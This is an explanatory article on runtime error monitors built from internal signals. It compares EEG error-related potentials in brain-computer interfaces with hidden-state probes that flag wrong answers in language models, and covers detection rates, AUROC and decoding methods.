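# Runtime monitors built on internal error signals, in brain-computer interfaces and language models

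## What an internal-signal monitor is

An internal-signal monitor checks a machine for mistakes while the machine runs, using activity that never appears in its output. This activity may be electrical signals in the operator's brain or the intermediate numbers a language model computes while producing an answer. When the activity resembles what usually accompanies errors, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system cancels its action, tries again or hands the case to a person.

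*Simultaneous Real-Time Detection of Motor Imagery and Error-Related Potentials* (Ferrez and Millán, 2008) describes an early demonstration with two volunteers. Each volunteer had to move a green square on a screen along a line of 20 positions to a target at most three steps away. They imagined moving their left hand to send the square left, or their right foot to send it right. A computer inferred the imagined movement from one second of brain activity and moved the square one step. It was wrong about a third of the time. In the paper's example, the target is to the right but the square moves left. The volunteer notices, and the brain responds to the error. The computer detects that response 400 milliseconds after the wrong step and puts the square back, without the volunteer pressing a key or speaking.

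*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for small language models that run on a laptop or an organisation's own server, with no larger model to fall back on. When the model finishes an answer, the software takes the numbers the model computed for the last piece of text and converts them into a probability that the answer is right. If the probability is too low, the model tries again, reasoning step by step. If the new answer also scores too low, the system withholds it and sends the question to a person. On multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the system sent 8.7% of the questions to a person. This removed 32% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have delivered, nearly four times as many as sending the same number at random would have removed.

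### Why look inside

Both systems contain a runtime monitor. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor as something that observes a running system step by step, gives a verdict on the behaviour so far, and raises an alarm if that behaviour violates a specification. The alternative is to prove in advance that the system can never misbehave, but this requires an accurate model of everything the system might do, and nobody has one for a human brain or for a language model answering open questions.

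Systems that learn from data can fail in ways that are harder to notice than a crash or a time-out. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), they can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses falls. For example, a brain-computer interface can produce a valid step to the left when the user didn't want one, and a language model can give a well-formed but wrong answer to an exam question.

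Bollig's lecture notes give a formal example of an error that no monitor can detect, because the observer receives exactly the same sequence of observations with the error as without it. In a second example, the error leaves a visible trace shortly afterwards, and the observer can then infer what happened. Internal signals are worth reading because they may contain such a trace when the output does not.

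The case for using an internal signal is clear for the cursor, because the square's movement doesn't show what the user intended. It is less clear for language models, because generated text carries some evidence of error. The survey of the field in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) includes a text-only method that has the model answer the same question several times and measures how far the answers differ in meaning. ("Hallucination" is the field's loose term for false or inconsistent output.) A second language model can also read the text for errors.

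The detectors a developer can use depend largely on their access to the model, and *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) sorts detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors need only the text and work with any model. Gray-box detectors also need the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which commercial services commonly expose. White-box detectors need the model's internal numbers, so in practice the detector's operator must also host the model.

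The companies that build the largest models also host them, and at least one already reads their internals in service. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work that informed Google's deployment of internal-signal monitors in Gemini, its main language model. They give cost as the motive, since having a second model of similar size read every exchange could double the bill, whereas an internal monitor reuses numbers the first model has already computed. However, their monitors are designed to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, not wrong answers from the model.

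### Brain signals

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device. The BCI Society's definition, quoted in *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation* (Cantillo-Negrete, Rodríguez-García and colleagues, 2026), also requires the conversion to happen in nearly real time and produce something functionally useful. Non-surgical interfaces mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the summed electrical activity of millions of neurons. EEG measures the timing of brain activity very precisely but its location only roughly.

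Some of that activity is a response to a particular event, such as a flash of light, and follows it at a fairly regular delay. Such a response is called an event-related potential. It is small compared with the brain's other activity, so psychologists usually repeat the event many times and average the recordings. Averaging reduces the unrelated activity by roughly the square root of the number of repetitions, so a hundred repetitions cut it to about a tenth. The error-related potential (ErrP), a brief series of waves that occurs after a person notices an error, is one of these responses. A monitor that cancels individual errors can't average over many of them first, so it has to detect the ErrP in a single recording.

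The ErrP indicates that something went wrong. The commands come from other brain signals, most often one of two kinds. One is motor imagery, which the volunteers with the green square used. Imagining a movement changes the strength of certain rhythms over the brain's movement areas, including one at 8 to 12 cycles per second, and software can learn which change belongs to which imagined movement. Cantillo-Negrete and colleagues put the practical limit for motor imagery at two to four commands.

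The P300 speller allows a much larger choice. The P300 is a positive wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare or awaited stimulus. *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* (Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi, 2010) describes a version in which the user looks at a six-by-six grid of letters and symbols while whole rows and columns flash in random order. A flash that includes the desired letter evokes a P300. After five rounds of twelve flashes, the computer picks the row and column that most probably evoked the wave and displays the letter where they cross. If an ErrP follows the display, the system deletes the letter. The computer can use five responses to each row and column to choose a letter, but only one response to detect a mistake.

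### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector using the preceding text. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state, or activation. The model converts the final layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

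Most of what the hidden states contain never reaches the reader, who receives only the chosen tokens. A probe is a small classifier that people train to recover some property from those vectors, such as whether an answer is correct. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

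Here $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the numbers in the hidden state, $w_1$ to $w_d$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights 0.8, 0.3 and −1 and a constant of −0.2. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the sigmoid would turn it into about 0.65. The arithmetic is the same for real hidden states, which have thousands of numbers.

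To find the weights, a developer collects many answers, marks each one right or wrong, and uses logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, to find the weights that best separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Alkiek and colleagues apply their probe to a single hidden state, at the last token of the answer. Kramár and colleagues need a verdict on a whole prompt, so they start from a version that averages the weighted sums over all its tokens. The classifier that Dal Seno and colleagues trained to find ErrPs in EEG is also a weighted sum, with voltages in place of hidden-state numbers.

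### Hits and false alarms

The monitors in Bollig's formal treatment give a verdict only when the observations make it certain. A classifier applied to EEG or hidden states instead produces a score. It will sometimes miss an error and sometimes raise a false alarm, so any account of its quality needs at least two numbers, one for each kind of mistake.

Ferrez and Millán's results show which two. Averaged over the volunteers, about 32 of every 100 steps went the wrong way. The detector recognised 78.8% of the wrong steps and 84.7% of the right ones, which works out as follows in whole steps:

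| | Alarm: step cancelled | No alarm: step stands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| Right steps | 10 | 58 | 68 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of real errors that raise an alarm, here 25 of 32, or 78%. In other fields it is called sensitivity or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of correct cases that raise an alarm, here 10 of 68, or 15%.

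The paper's main result is that error detection cut the error rate from around 30% to 7%. The table shows that the 7% is the seven wrong steps that remain out of all 100 attempted. Only 65 steps remain in total, so about one in nine of them is wrong. The user also loses ten correct steps, but the result is still a large improvement.

The medical-question system performed quite differently on the same measures. When it had to answer every question, it was right 85.7% of the time. The share of questions it handed to a person and the share of wrong answers this removed imply a hit rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It missed about two-thirds of its errors, and nearly half of the questions it handed over were ones it had answered correctly.

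Its detector was not necessarily worse. Every such monitor has a threshold, the score at which it raises the alarm, and a stricter or laxer threshold would have changed the numbers in the table. The usual way to compare detectors without fixing a threshold is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct case. If three wrong answers have error scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

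Alkiek and colleagues report the same figure, 0.83, for their answer probe on the medical questions. Ferrez and Millán published only one pair of rates, not a curve, but straight lines from that point to the corners of the plot enclose an area of 0.82. Much of the gap between the two hit rates may therefore come from where the designers set the alarm threshold.

### From signal to action

A usable monitor needs more than a good AUROC, because it has several connected parts and a weak part limits every part that depends on it.

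An internal-signal monitor first needs a signal, something measurable that differs between errors and correct cases. Such signals are long established in people, and there is recent evidence for them in language models. For example, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden states just after an answer help predict whether the model will judge that answer wrong.

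Decoding turns the signal into a score for each case. It usually requires labeled examples of errors, which can be scarce. A speller, for example, yields at most one error response per letter typed. Some designs don't need labeled errors. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a robot monitor that learns, from successful runs alone, to estimate progress on a task from the robot's hidden states. The monitor compares this estimate with the progress a successful run would normally have made by that time.

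The threshold then turns the score into a yes or no. The best threshold depends on how harmful missed errors and false alarms are, and on how common errors are.

Timing matters because an alarm is useful only while there is still something to prevent. In one of Bollig's examples, every error in a system eventually becomes detectable, but the delay has no upper limit, so a monitor might always detect errors too late. Waiting 400 milliseconds was acceptable for the cursor because a step on a screen is easy to undo, but a robot arm's movement or an email sent by an agent may not be.

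When the monitor flags a likely error, the system acts on it. The cursor system only cancelled the wrong step and left the user to try again. A language model can decline to answer or act (abstention), or the system can pass the case to a stronger checker or a person (escalation). How well escalation works depends on how well that checker or person handles the case.

Finally, a signal that marks errors can also be used for training. Ferrez and Millán suggested using ErrPs to adapt the interface to its user, and Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned their language model so that its hidden states would predict correctness better. But once training changes the system that produces the signal, the signal may no longer track errors as it did before.

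The two technologies also differ in where the error signal comes from. The ErrP comes from a person who knows where the square was supposed to go, which the interface does not. In a language model, the same network, with the same gaps in what it learned, produces both the answer and the hidden states used to detect a bad one. If the model learned a falsehood in training, its hidden states might show no sign of doubt. The central question is whether hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, early enough and on unfamiliar enough material for a system to use them to decide when to abstain or escalate.

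## How the brain responds to an error

People usually know when they have pressed the wrong key. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes experiments in which the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt had people press keys at speed and signal their own mistakes. Given a second to respond, young adults signaled 79% of their errors, taking about 700 milliseconds. They were much faster when they corrected an error by pressing the right key, which took about 250 milliseconds on average and sometimes less than 20. Twenty milliseconds is too short to notice a mistake and then plan a new movement, so the brain must already have been preparing the right response when the person pressed the wrong key.

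The first electrical evidence of error monitoring came from electrodes implanted in patients' brains. In 1968 the Soviet neurophysiologist Natalia Bekhtereva and her colleague V. B. Gretchin reported that activity at these electrodes changed when the patients made mistakes. Bekhtereva called this an "error detector". Around 1990 two groups, Michael Falkenstein's in Dortmund and William Gehring's in the United States, found an error response in scalp EEG. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* credits Falkenstein's group with the discovery and Gehring's with confirming it soon after. Falkenstein called the response the error negativity (Ne) and Gehring called it the error-related negativity (ERN), and many papers still use the combined label Ne/ERN.

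Both groups used speeded choice tasks, in which a stimulus appears and the volunteer presses one of several keys as fast as possible. Averaging requires many errors, and adults make few without time pressure. The most common version is now the flanker task. The volunteer might press the left key for a central H and the right key for a central S, ignoring the letters on either side. In SSHSS, the outer letters correspond to the wrong key. Error rates on such trials can exceed 20%, according to *Metacognition in human decision-making*.

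### The ERN and the Pe

The error-related negativity (ERN) is a brief dip in voltage over the front and centre of the scalp. It peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after the wrong key press (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, *Errare machinale est*, 2014). It begins before the key goes down, just after the muscles of the wrong hand become active. A broader positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds and is strongest further back on the head.

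The error-related negativity (ERN) and error positivity (Pe) are both small compared with ordinary scalp EEG, which runs at about 20 to 100 microvolts (Ferrez, 2007, *Error-Related EEG Potentials in Brain-Computer Interfaces*). In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) measured an average ERN of 1.75 microvolts in their clearest condition and a Pe of just under 3 microvolts.

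*Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* lists studies that found the ERN after errors made with the feet, voice and eyes, not just the hands. A smaller ERN also follows partial errors, in which the wrong hand's muscles twitch but the person stops in time and presses the correct key.

The ERN probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip near the front of each hemisphere's inner face. Yeung and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence: calculations that infer the source from scalp voltages, brain scans, and recordings in monkeys. When researchers recorded EEG and brain scans simultaneously, the size of the ERN on each trial tracked activity only in that area. The source of the Pe is less certain. The Pe may be a variant of the P300, the wave that the P300 speller uses, in which case it would come from a wide network.

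### Four triggers

A person can learn of an error in several ways, and the timing of the brain's response depends on which. Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, distinguish four kinds of ErrP by what triggers them:

| Kind | Trigger | Main waves, timed from the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Response ErrP | The person presses the wrong key | Negative at 50–100 ms (ERN), positive at 200–500 ms (Pe) |
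| Feedback ErrP | A display shows that an earlier choice was wrong | Negative at 200–300 ms |
| Observation ErrP | The person sees someone or something else make an error | Negative at about 250 ms |
| Interaction ErrP | An interface carries out a command the user did not intend | Positive at about 200 ms, negative at 250 ms, positive at 320 ms |

After a slip of the hand, the brain already has information about the movement it ordered. In the other three cases the person must first see what happened, and Ferrez gives this as the reason the waves come later. A gambling task that he repeated with one volunteer shows this. The volunteer picks one of four circles, which stand for balloons, and then sees either a row of dollar signs or a row of Xs. The volunteer can't tell that the balloon is empty until the Xs appear, so the negative wave comes about 250 milliseconds after them.

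The interaction ErrP matters most for a brain-computer interface. Schalk and colleagues had already found error responses in four people using an interface. To measure these responses without the complication of unreliable brain control, Ferrez had five volunteers press keys to move a cursor towards a target, and the computer deliberately moved it the wrong way on 20% of steps. Subtracting the average response to correct steps from the average response to wrong ones gave the three peaks in the table, plus a broader negative wave at about 450 milliseconds. The pattern was very similar when the volunteers came back about three months later.

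Six volunteers, four of whom had done the key-press version, then imagined movements instead of pressing keys. The computer still scripted the errors. Their waves arrived about 30 milliseconds later than in the key-press version. Ferrez suggests that the brain needs this time to stop concentrating on the imagined movement and process what the cursor has done. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a comparison by Iturrate and colleagues in which six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot and a real one. The timing of the peaks differed between devices, but their size and overall shape did not.

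### What the ERN measures

Researchers still disagree about what the ERN measures. The most common early explanation was that the brain compares the response it made with the one it should have made, and the ERN marks a mismatch. Yeung and colleagues object that the ERN starts while the wrong response is still more active than the right one, so the brain does not yet have a settled right answer to use in the comparison.

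They propose that the ERN reflects conflict between responses. In their model of the flanker task, each possible response has an activation level, and conflict is the product of the two levels:

$$\text{conflict} = k \times a_{\text{right}} \times a_{\text{wrong}}$$

The constant $k$ is the strength with which the two responses inhibit each other, and conflict is zero if either activation is zero or below. Suppose $k$ is 1. Just after an error, the wrong response's activation might be 0.6, while the right one's has risen to 0.5 as the brain continues to process the letters. Conflict is then 0.3. After a correct press, the right response's activation might be 0.8 and the wrong one's below zero, so there is no conflict. In the simulations, the extra conflict on error trials peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, about when the real ERN peaks.

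The model also explains a finding that critics had used against it. People show a larger ERN when they make a mistake on an easy display, such as HHHHH, than on a conflicting one, while a theory about conflict seems to predict the opposite. Because nothing in HHHHH supports the wrong key, the right response becomes active quickly after a wrong press, and the two responses overlap more strongly. The model also predicts that when people answer a difficult trial correctly, conflict comes before the key press. Yeung and colleagues tested this with EEG and found the predicted pattern in an earlier negative wave called the N2.

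Their simulations also show that a monitor can catch errors without access to the right answer. In a condition where the model erred 15% of the time, a detector that only added up conflict after each response caught 92% of errors, and over 80% of its alarms were correct. It had to start counting about 100 milliseconds after the response, because some conflict lingers after correct responses too. Rabbitt's volunteers caught 80% to 95% of their errors when they had enough time.

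The conflict theory has trouble explaining the brain's response to feedback. A negative wave can follow unfavorable feedback even when the person has made no response, so there are no competing responses to produce conflict. The model also does not produce the small ERN-like wave that some studies have found after correct responses.

Holroyd and Coles proposed a theory in 2002 that handles feedback more easily. They argued that the ERN reflects a reward prediction error, a signal the brain's dopamine system sends to the anterior cingulate when events turn out worse than expected. In its simplest form, the signal is the outcome minus the expected outcome. If a correct step counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a user who expects the cursor to go the right way 80% of the time gets a signal of −0.8 from an error, while one who expects 50% gets −0.5. A slip, a row of Xs and a cursor that moves the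 wrong way can all be worse than expected, so one mechanism can account for all three. Yeung and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't predict activity in the anterior cingulate on correct trials. It therefore can't explain why the N2 seems to come from the same place as the ERN.

Fleming and Daw (2017) asked how people can judge their own decisions to be wrong. If the judgement uses only the evidence that drove the choice, the chosen option always looks at least as likely as the alternative, so confidence in a two-way choice never drops below 50%. In their second-order model, a separate evaluation uses its own sample of evidence, which partly overlaps with the first, and also treats the action itself as evidence. Suppose the deciding process is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, and the evaluation has independent evidence favouring the other option by 10 to 1. The odds that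 the choice was right are then 4 to 10, a probability of about 29%, and the person reports an error. The more the two samples overlap, the fewer errors the evaluation can detect, a limit that would also apply to a language model's self-evaluation.

The second-order model describes judgements and does not specify a brain wave. If it has an EEG counterpart, the Pe is the better candidate, because its size varies with people's confidence in their own answers.

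Dumsky and colleagues tested whether people can be aware of an error without an ERN. Their volunteers had three keys, and the outer letters always called for a different key from the central one. On a third of trials, a meaningless pattern appeared in place of the central letter, so the volunteers couldn't know which key was right, but they knew that the outer letters' key was wrong. They sometimes pressed it anyway, and afterwards reported whether they had made an error. Of the 33 volunteers, 21 could do this reliably. Those 21 reported 82% of these errors, with a clear Pe and no detectable ERN.

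The missing ERN counts against the idea that people become aware of errors only through accumulated conflict. It fits better with the idea that the brain evaluates responses using any available evidence, including a rule about which key is always wrong. It doesn't help distinguish between the mismatch, conflict and prediction error accounts, since Dumsky and colleagues argue that all three require the brain to represent the right response.

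The evidence for a missing ERN is good but not conclusive. The hidden-letter condition had no correct responses, so the researchers used correct responses from a condition with a briefly visible letter for comparison. When they instead used those from a condition where the letter was visible for longer, a small negative difference appeared, which they attributed to the masking. The direct test of whether the two waves behave differently also narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.054). However, Di Gregorio and colleagues had earlier found a Pe without an ERN in the same kind of task.

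### Awareness, importance and size

The ERN can appear after errors that people don't notice, and studies disagree about whether it is larger after errors they do notice. The Pe correlates much more closely with awareness, and some experiments find it only after errors that people report.

The ERN also grows when errors matter more, for example when the instructions stress accuracy over speed. Some studies have found that people slow down on the trial after a large ERN, as they would if it made them more careful, but *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* describes the evidence for the ERN's effects on behaviour as conflicting.

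*EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the brain responds more strongly to a machine's larger errors. Sixteen people steered a cursor to a target with a joystick, and on 30% of trials the cursor suddenly veered away from the direction they were steering. The angle was 20, 40 or 60 degrees in the first two sessions, and ranged from 3 to 60 degrees in steps of 3 in the third. Larger angles produced larger and earlier EEG waves. The same relationship appeared in a control experiment, including when people only watched a playback.

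The researchers also trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an error had occurred. In the third session, its average output rose from about 0.2 with no rotation to 0.86 at 60 degrees. Most of the rise came before 30 degrees, after which the output levelled off. An earlier study may have found no difference between rotations of 45 and 180 degrees because both angles lie on the flat part of the curve.

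When asked whether they had seen a rotation, people began to answer "maybe" at about 8 degrees and "yes" at about 12. The threshold estimated from each person's EEG correlated moderately (0.60) with the threshold from their answers. The third session had only about six trials per angle for each person, so the individual estimates are rough. But *Brain-Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* supports the general finding for small rotations, with a Pe that grew steadily between 3 and 12 degrees in 32 people. A monitor that relies on ErrPs will tend to miss slight errors because the user barely sees them.

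### Rarity, eye movements and attention

Most of these experiments make errors rare, and any rare event in a stream of common ones evokes a negative wave at about 200 milliseconds, followed by a P300. If a cursor moves the wrong way on one step in five, the supposed error potential might therefore reflect only surprise.

Ferrez tested whether rarity explains the signal by raising the error rate to 50%, making wrong steps as common as right ones. The waves kept the same timing but became smaller. In *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chavarriaga and Millán (2010) found similar but weaker waves at a 40% error rate in people watching a machine act. Rarity therefore strengthens the signal but does not explain all of it. Both experiments were small, and Ferrez accepts that the ordinary response to rare events may contribute when only 20% of steps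 are wrong.

The weaker response is also what the reward prediction theory predicts, since an error is less of a disappointment to someone who expects many. This is inconvenient for engineers, because the interfaces that most need a monitor, those that make many mistakes, will get a weaker error signal from their users.

Eye movements are another possible source of false signals. The eyes generate voltages much larger than an ErrP, and people may look in a different direction, or blink more, when a cursor goes the wrong way. Ferrez averaged trials separately for left and right targets. The signals after errors looked alike on both sides, as did those after correct steps, but the two kinds of signal differed. The waves were also strongest over the front and centre of the scalp, whereas blinks would be strongest at the very front. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that eye movements have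 little influence on the signals that classifiers use, but advise checking for them in any experiment with moving objects.

Attention also changes the signal. Ferrez's first experiment used two progress bars instead of a cursor, and an error added a step to the wrong bar without undoing any progress on the correct one. The cursor experiment produced waves about twice as large, perhaps because each error moved the cursor away from its target. The two experiments used different displays and small groups, so engagement may not be the whole explanation. But Chavarriaga and colleagues report that people tend to produce smaller ErrPs when they watch a device than when they control it.

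Watching an error is enough to produce a response in the brain. *To Err Is Human* (Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán, 2007) describes an experiment in which three men watched a cursor they could not control, which moved away from its target on about 20% of steps. All three produced error potentials, and a classifier could recognise these potentials above chance in single recordings made seven weeks after the ones it was trained on.

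## Decoding an error potential from a single trial

In a single trial, background EEG activity largely hides the error potential, so decoders first remove as much irrelevant activity as they can, then combine what remains into a single score.

### From electrodes to features

Most of the decoders that Chavarriaga and colleagues reviewed in 2014 follow the same steps. They use a few electrodes over the front and centre of the scalp, typically Cz at the top of the head and FCz just in front of it. A low-pass filter removes signals faster than 10 or 20 cycles per second, including much of the muscle activity, and keeps the slower error potential. The decoder then takes a window, usually from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the cursor moves or the letter appears, which covers the main peaks of the interaction ErrP.

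The voltages in that window are the classifier's input features. Because the filtered signal changes slowly, 60 samples per second are enough, and at that rate two electrodes give 48 features. Some decoders instead average the voltages over short overlapping stretches. Others start with many electrodes and keep the features that best separate errors from correct trials in the training data.

Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) point out in *ERP-XTTN* that many evaluations use filters that draw on later samples as well as earlier ones. A live system doesn't have the later samples, so the published accuracies can be higher than it would achieve.

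### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is among the most common classifiers for ErrPs. It compares a new trial with the average error and the average correct trial, and allows for noise that the features share:

$$s = \mathbf{w}^\top\left(\mathbf{x} - \frac{\boldsymbol\mu_E + \boldsymbol\mu_C}{2}\right) + \ln\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_C}, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol\mu_E - \boldsymbol\mu_C)$$

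Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of features from the new trial, and $\boldsymbol\mu_E$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_C$ are the average features of error and correct trials in the training data. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies from trial to trial and how the features vary together. The last term depends on $\pi_E$ and $\pi_C$, the shares of error and correct trials in that data. If the score $s$ is above zero, the trial is classified as an error.

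Suppose there are only two features, the voltages at 250 and 320 milliseconds. They average −4 and 6 microvolts after errors, and 0 and 2 after correct steps. Each has a variance of 25, and their covariance is 15. The weights are then −0.4 and 0.4. If the training data contain equal numbers of errors and correct steps, the last term is zero and the score is 0.4 times the difference between the two voltages (later minus earlier), minus 2.4. A trial with voltages of 0 and 8 scores 0.8, so the classifier labels it an error. A slow drift that added 5 microvolts to both voltages would not change the score, because the subtraction cancels it.

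LDA suits small, noisy data sets because it estimates only the average of each class and one covariance matrix that both classes share. Its boundary is flat, so it can't bend to fit individual odd trials. If the noise follows a normal distribution with the same covariance in both classes, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average.

The covariance matrix is the weak point. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, condensed the recordings from 61 electrodes to about 140 features per person. A covariance matrix for 140 features has 9,870 distinct entries, and they had 240 training trials from each person, only 72 of them errors. Like many others, they used a version called shrinkage LDA, which replaces the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ with a compromise:

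$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\lambda)\hat\Sigma + \lambda\nu I$$

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, ν is the average variance of the features, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A larger λ moves the covariances closer to zero and the variances closer to their average, so chance correlations in a small sample carry less weight.

### Spatial filters, Riemannian methods and neural networks

A spatial filter adds up the signals from several electrodes, with weights that bring out the response of interest. In xDAWN, the weights are set to make the response to an event as large as possible relative to the rest of the EEG. *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) calls spatial filters the field's first breakthrough, because they made even simple classifiers much more accurate.

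Yasemin (2022), in *Single trial detection of error-related potentials in brain-machine interfaces*, compared combinations of features and classifiers on 11 data sets and found shrinkage LDA the most robust classifier. It scored about 67 out of 100 with the two electrodes FCz and Cz, 69 with xDAWN, 71 with another spatial filter and 72 with averages over overlapping windows. Accuracy also depended heavily on the volunteers' task and the quality of the signal.

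Riemannian methods describe each trial by its covariance matrix, which records how the voltages at the electrodes vary together. They measure the distance between two matrices by ratios instead of differences. With a single electrode, the matrix is one variance, and the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 2 to 4. If an electrode's contact changes and all its voltages double, the distances between trials stay the same. The matrices form a curved space, which the software flattens around the average matrix so that an ordinary classifier can work in it.

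A plain covariance matrix doesn't capture the order of events within a trial, which matters for an ErrP. In *Towards the Classification of Error-Related Potentials using Riemannian Geometry*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this by stacking each trial on top of the average error response and the average correct response, so that the matrix also reflects how closely the trial follows each average. Seven people judged which of two discs was brighter, then heard a high tone if they were right or a low tone if they were wrong. The Riemannian method classified 78.2% of trials correctly, compared with 75.9% for a method that used averages and standard deviations from four time windows. The difference was significant in three of the seven people. The pitch of the tones may have contributed to the signal, although Tang and colleagues expect its contribution to be small.

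Neural networks learn their own filters from the recordings. The most widely used, EEGNet, can be very small: Wyman and Hirshfield's three-electrode version has 2,017 adjustable numbers. They compared it with EEG-Deformer, a transformer network with about 560,000, with xDAWN followed by a Riemannian classifier, and with their own ERP-XTTN, which matches the peaks in a trial to template waves. They tested each decoder only on people whose data it had not used in training. The table gives the AUROC with three electrodes and then with all of them (27, 64 and 30 respectively):

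| Errors | EEGNet | EEG-Deformer | xDAWN + Riemannian | ERP-XTTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor moves away from the target after a key press (11 people) | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Cursor moves the wrong way while the person watches (6 people) | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Person presses the wrong key in a flanker task (40 people) | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

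EEGNet did best on all three with three electrodes, but usually by a small margin, and the much larger transformer gained almost nothing from its size. For key-press errors, adding electrodes helped more than changing the classifier. Results also varied more between people than between methods, with a standard deviation between people of roughly 0.1 with three electrodes. In 2014, Chavarriaga and colleagues also had the impression that the methods performed about equally well, and that differences between small groups of volunteers probably explained most of the gaps.

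### Accuracy when errors are rare

The studies in the 2014 review often reported accuracies of 70% to 80%. More recent results extended above and below that range. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found average accuracies between 54% and 87.2% in 13 articles on people working with robots. The lowest average came from a test with only two people, and all the experiments took place in laboratories.

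Some higher scores may not reflect error potentials alone. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, had 12 people watch a computer-controlled figure move through a maze and press a button when it went the wrong way. Using a single electrode, their best version of EEGNet reached 81.7% with visual information alone and up to 91.2% when sounds and vibrations accompanied the movement. But they took the error trials from around the button press and the correct trials from around the moment the figure reached a junction, so a classifier could do well partly by detecting the button press. Liu and colleagues found no clear sign of movement-related activity on the scalp but accept that they can't rule it out.

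Plain accuracy is also a poor measure when errors are rare. If 20% of steps are wrong, a decoder that never raises an alarm is 80% accurate. Many recent studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of correct trials that the decoder recognises as correct. The decoder that never raises an alarm scores 50% on this measure.

Decoders usually recognise correct trials better than errors. In one study that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, people steered a cursor whose position they felt as vibrations on the torso, and the decoder recognised about 70% of correct trials but only 50% of errors. This is probably because most training sets contain far more correct trials than errors. With few error trials, the estimate of the average error potential is noisy, and many classifiers learn to favour the more common class.

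The LDA example shows how strong the second effect can be. If the training set has equal numbers of errors and correct steps, and the voltages are normally distributed, the classifier recognises 81% of each. If only 20% of the training trials are errors, the last term of the formula becomes ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The trial that scored 0.8 now scores −0.59 and is classified as a correct step. The classifier now recognises 95% of correct steps but only 55% of errors, yet its overall accuracy on data with the same 20% error rate rises to 87%.

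Designers can correct for the rarity of errors by giving them more weight in training or by moving the decision threshold. Wyman and Hirshfield, in whose data about 11% of key presses were wrong, weighted the classes when training EEGNet but not when training the Riemannian classifier. With all electrodes, the two classifiers ranked trials about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 their balanced accuracies were 87% and 76%. Most of the gap in balanced accuracy therefore probably came from the threshold.

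However, weighting can't make up for having too few examples. When nine people typed numbers that a computer dictated, they got between 0.4% and 3.6% of keystrokes wrong, and the decoder's balanced accuracy was only about 60%.

### New sessions, people and tasks

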